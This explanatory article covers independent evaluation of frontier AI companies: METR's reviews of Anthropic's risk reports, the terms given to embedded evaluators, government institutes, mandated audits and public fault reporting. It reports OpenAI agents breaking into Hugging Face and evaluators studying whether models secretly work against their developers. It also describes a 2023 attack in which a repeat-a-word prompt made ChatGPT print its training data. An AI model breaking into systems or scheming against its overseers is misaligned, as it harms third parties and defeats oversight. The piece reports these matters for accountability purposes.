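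Anthropic concluded in its February report that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low because the model couldn't easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model scored too high on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. If one researcher in ten disagreed with the majority, a random sample of 16 would include no dissenters nearly a fifth of the time. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version.

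METR had much more information for the August report. Its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the researchers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. They also said the public report understated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, published by KSL.

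Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, close to METR's estimate of about 2 times, which had a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed the difference to its use of data on newer, unreleased models. It also dismissed, as very weak evidence, informal polls in which Anthropic's employees had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

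The outside reviews therefore corrected the company's reasoning more than its main conclusion. Both reviews covered one company that had invited the reviewers in, so they can't show what outsiders would find at a company that keeps them out.

Readers also can't check METR's estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but it also suits Anthropic's interest in keeping the information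 from competitors.

Competing companies can also test each other's AI systems. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results, according to OpenAI. A competitor has the skill and computing power to test well and no reason to flatter its rival. But it has a reason to find faults, and both companies would lose if the public came to distrust AI in general.

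### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Later that month Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, though the two had yet to settle the terms. Anthropic announced METR's access in October and OpenAI announced four arrangements in November, but none of the arrangements at either company involves a university.

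| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff; Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
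| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | OpenAI sets the run; METR sets priorities within it |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The insides of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

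Anthropic's terms for METR are the most generous. METR's staff have company computers and desks, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customers' data or legally privileged documents, and they usually can't see the design of the models. Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially.

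OpenAI's agreements are narrower. They don't include access to the company's internal Slack messages, and evaluators can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that conversations with staff show evaluators what they are missing, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, that there were no standards for such work yet, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

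If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company delay or weaken a finding that began with a worried employee. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes these terms in his newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and adds that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

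Companies can influence evaluators without a formal veto. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI. Their planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits, and they received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last one, after pointing out gaps. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that the researchers changed their report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by their findings, but admitted that when deciding what to write and cut, they had also considered whether a harsh report would deter companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

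This admission was unusually honest and reveals a problem that better contracts can't fully solve. Evaluators who need an invitation have a reason to soften their criticism. Professors who work on public models have less to lose by being critical, but they can examine much less.

### Universities, nonprofits and governments compared

The table describes typical cases.

| | Universities | Nonprofit evaluators | Government institutes |
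|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Public products and open-weight models | From public products to employee-like access | Models before release, usually by voluntary agreement |
| Speed | Months to years | Days to months | Days to months |
| Money | Grants, gifts and students' time | Donations, sometimes with free model use or company fees | Taxes |
| Freedom to publish | High | High for public models; companies can redact the rest | Depends on ministers, secrecy rules and agreements with companies |
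| Staying power | Decades for tenured professors, a few years for their teams | As long as donors pay and companies cooperate | Until a government changes its mind |

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to KSL. Other evaluators do charge. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to assess it, while saying that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture also sells its clients advice on using Claude, which gives it a second reason to keep Anthropic happy.

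Britain's AI Security Institute is the strongest government tester outside the United States, and perhaps anywhere. The £120 million it received in the autumn budget lets it plan without asking companies for fees. It still depends on them for access, and government and company support can quickly become entangled. The same budget includes a new programme on AI and biological weapons, which will cost the government £165 million and receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK. At the companies' own prices, their contribution may be larger than the government's.

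Governments can get access that nobody else can. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the US government review its models before release (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). But this arrangement is voluntary, and governments change the priorities of their testing institutes. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and four months later the United States replaced "Safety" with "Standards and Innovation" in the name of its own. Both institutes kept testing for dangers such as AI help with weapons but focused less on subjects like bias.

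Tenure matters most when a finding is unwelcome. Besiroglu and colleagues cite as an example a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, written by academics and Google employees. Google forced out one of the employees, Timnit Gebru, in a dispute over the paper, though it described her departure as a resignation. Her co-author Emily Bender, at the University of Washington, kept her job. An evaluator on a six-week contract is in a weaker position than either, since the company can decline to renew the contract.

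### Audits required by law

A law could give evaluators access without an invitation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September 2026, relies on promises instead. The one-page accord calls for independent evaluation but doesn't describe how that evaluation should work. Its signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

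An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires the largest frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). No state had required this before. These developers will no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny by not inviting it, but the audits will reveal little unless auditors can see internal records and interview staff freely.

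Financial auditing shows what can go wrong when companies choose and pay their own auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors. No such board inspects AI auditors, and few firms have the skills to audit AI systems.

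An annual audit can establish whether a company ran the safety tests it promised and acted on the results. But it will often come too late to affect the release of a particular model, because companies release several a year, and auditors working from a checklist are unlikely to discover a danger that nobody has thought of. Universities probably shouldn't become auditors, because that would tie up researchers in routine work. They could instead work out what the checklist should contain and test whether audits catch faults that researchers have planted.

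### Reporting faults from outside

People outside the company discover many faults in an AI system by chance. In 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever eventually made it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August and waited 90 days before publishing, as computer security researchers commonly do.

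That worked because the researchers were well known and understood the custom. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a system that would work for anyone. A person who finds a fault would fill in a standard report giving the model's version, the steps that produce the fault and the people it could harm. Every company would have to run a programme that accepts reports about many kinds of fault, not just security holes, and offer a safe harbour to people who follow its rules. A shared centre would pass each report to all the companies affected, since a trick that works on one model often works on others.

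The comparison with computer security has limits. A company can usually repair a security hole and tell whether the repair worked. A model that gives bad medical advice in 3% of conversations has no single line of code to fix, and further training may reduce that figure while making something else worse. Companies would also receive many poor reports, especially now that AI can write them, though a standard form would help staff sort the reports.

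Taking reports from the public costs companies little compared with hosting embedded evaluators, and it catches different problems. Six METR staff can read Anthropic's records, but millions of users will try requests that none of those six would think of.

### How late academic tests arrive

The lag between a model's release and academic tests of it is hard to measure, and the clearest figures are old. Besiroglu and colleagues report that in 2021, three years after Google released BERT, NeurIPS accepted 65 papers that studied it or its close relatives, about 3% of the total. Some of these papers tested BERT itself and others used it as a convenient example, so the figures show how long academics keep working with a model, not how long they take to start.

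Conference deadlines add to the delay. If a model comes out in June, just after the NeurIPS deadline, a paper about it can't appear there until December of the following year, 18 months after the release. A group can post a preprint sooner, but it still needs time to build a test and find the money to run it.

Other evaluators are faster, but not always by much. METR published its reviews of Anthropic's February and August 2026 reports on 8 May and 5 November, about three months after each report. According to METR's list, it had reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 by 12 March. Evaluators with early access can finish before a model's public release. OpenAI says outsiders have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4. Singh and colleagues published their study about five months after their first complaint to the Arena, which was quick for a project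 of that size.

A year's delay can make a test of one chatbot useless, but it barely affects some other studies. For example, the finding that publishing only the best of 27 scores inflates a ranking will still be true when all 27 models are obsolete.

### Tests that suit universities

Universities are therefore best at checking the tests themselves. A benchmark can contain wrong answers, reward long replies or let a model pass without the skill it is supposed to measure. Someone has to look for these problems, even though the work sells no product, and much of it needs only public data and statistics. Better methods also help the evaluators who do have access. METR's difficulty in February was partly that the existing tests had become too easy, and more access to Anthropic's offices would not have produced a harder one.

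Universities are also well suited to replication, provided they reward it. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models between 2017 and 2021. They found that about 81% of the papers by purely academic teams came with code, and estimated that the share was about 32 percentage points lower for purely company teams. The sample is small and the estimate is rough, but the gap fits the two groups' incentives. Without code, another group has to guess at the details, so a failed attempt to repeat the result proves little.

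Companies can see how people use their products, which academics usually can't, so they are better placed to find faults that appear only among millions of users. They have less reason to track what happens over several years to people who stop using a product. Suppose a government wants to know whether children who use an AI tutor learn more mathematics. Researchers could give the tutor to 50 of 100 schools, chosen at random, test all the pupils every year and compare the two groups after three years. The company would probably replace the model several times during the study, but that wouldn't invalidate the study, because the government wants to know about the effect of growing up with AI tutors in general.

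Such a study needs schools' cooperation, ethical approval and a team that will still exist in three years. Universities already run trials like this in education and medicine. To run this one without the tutor's maker as a sponsor, they would need public money. They would also need the company to promise to record which model each school used and when it changed.
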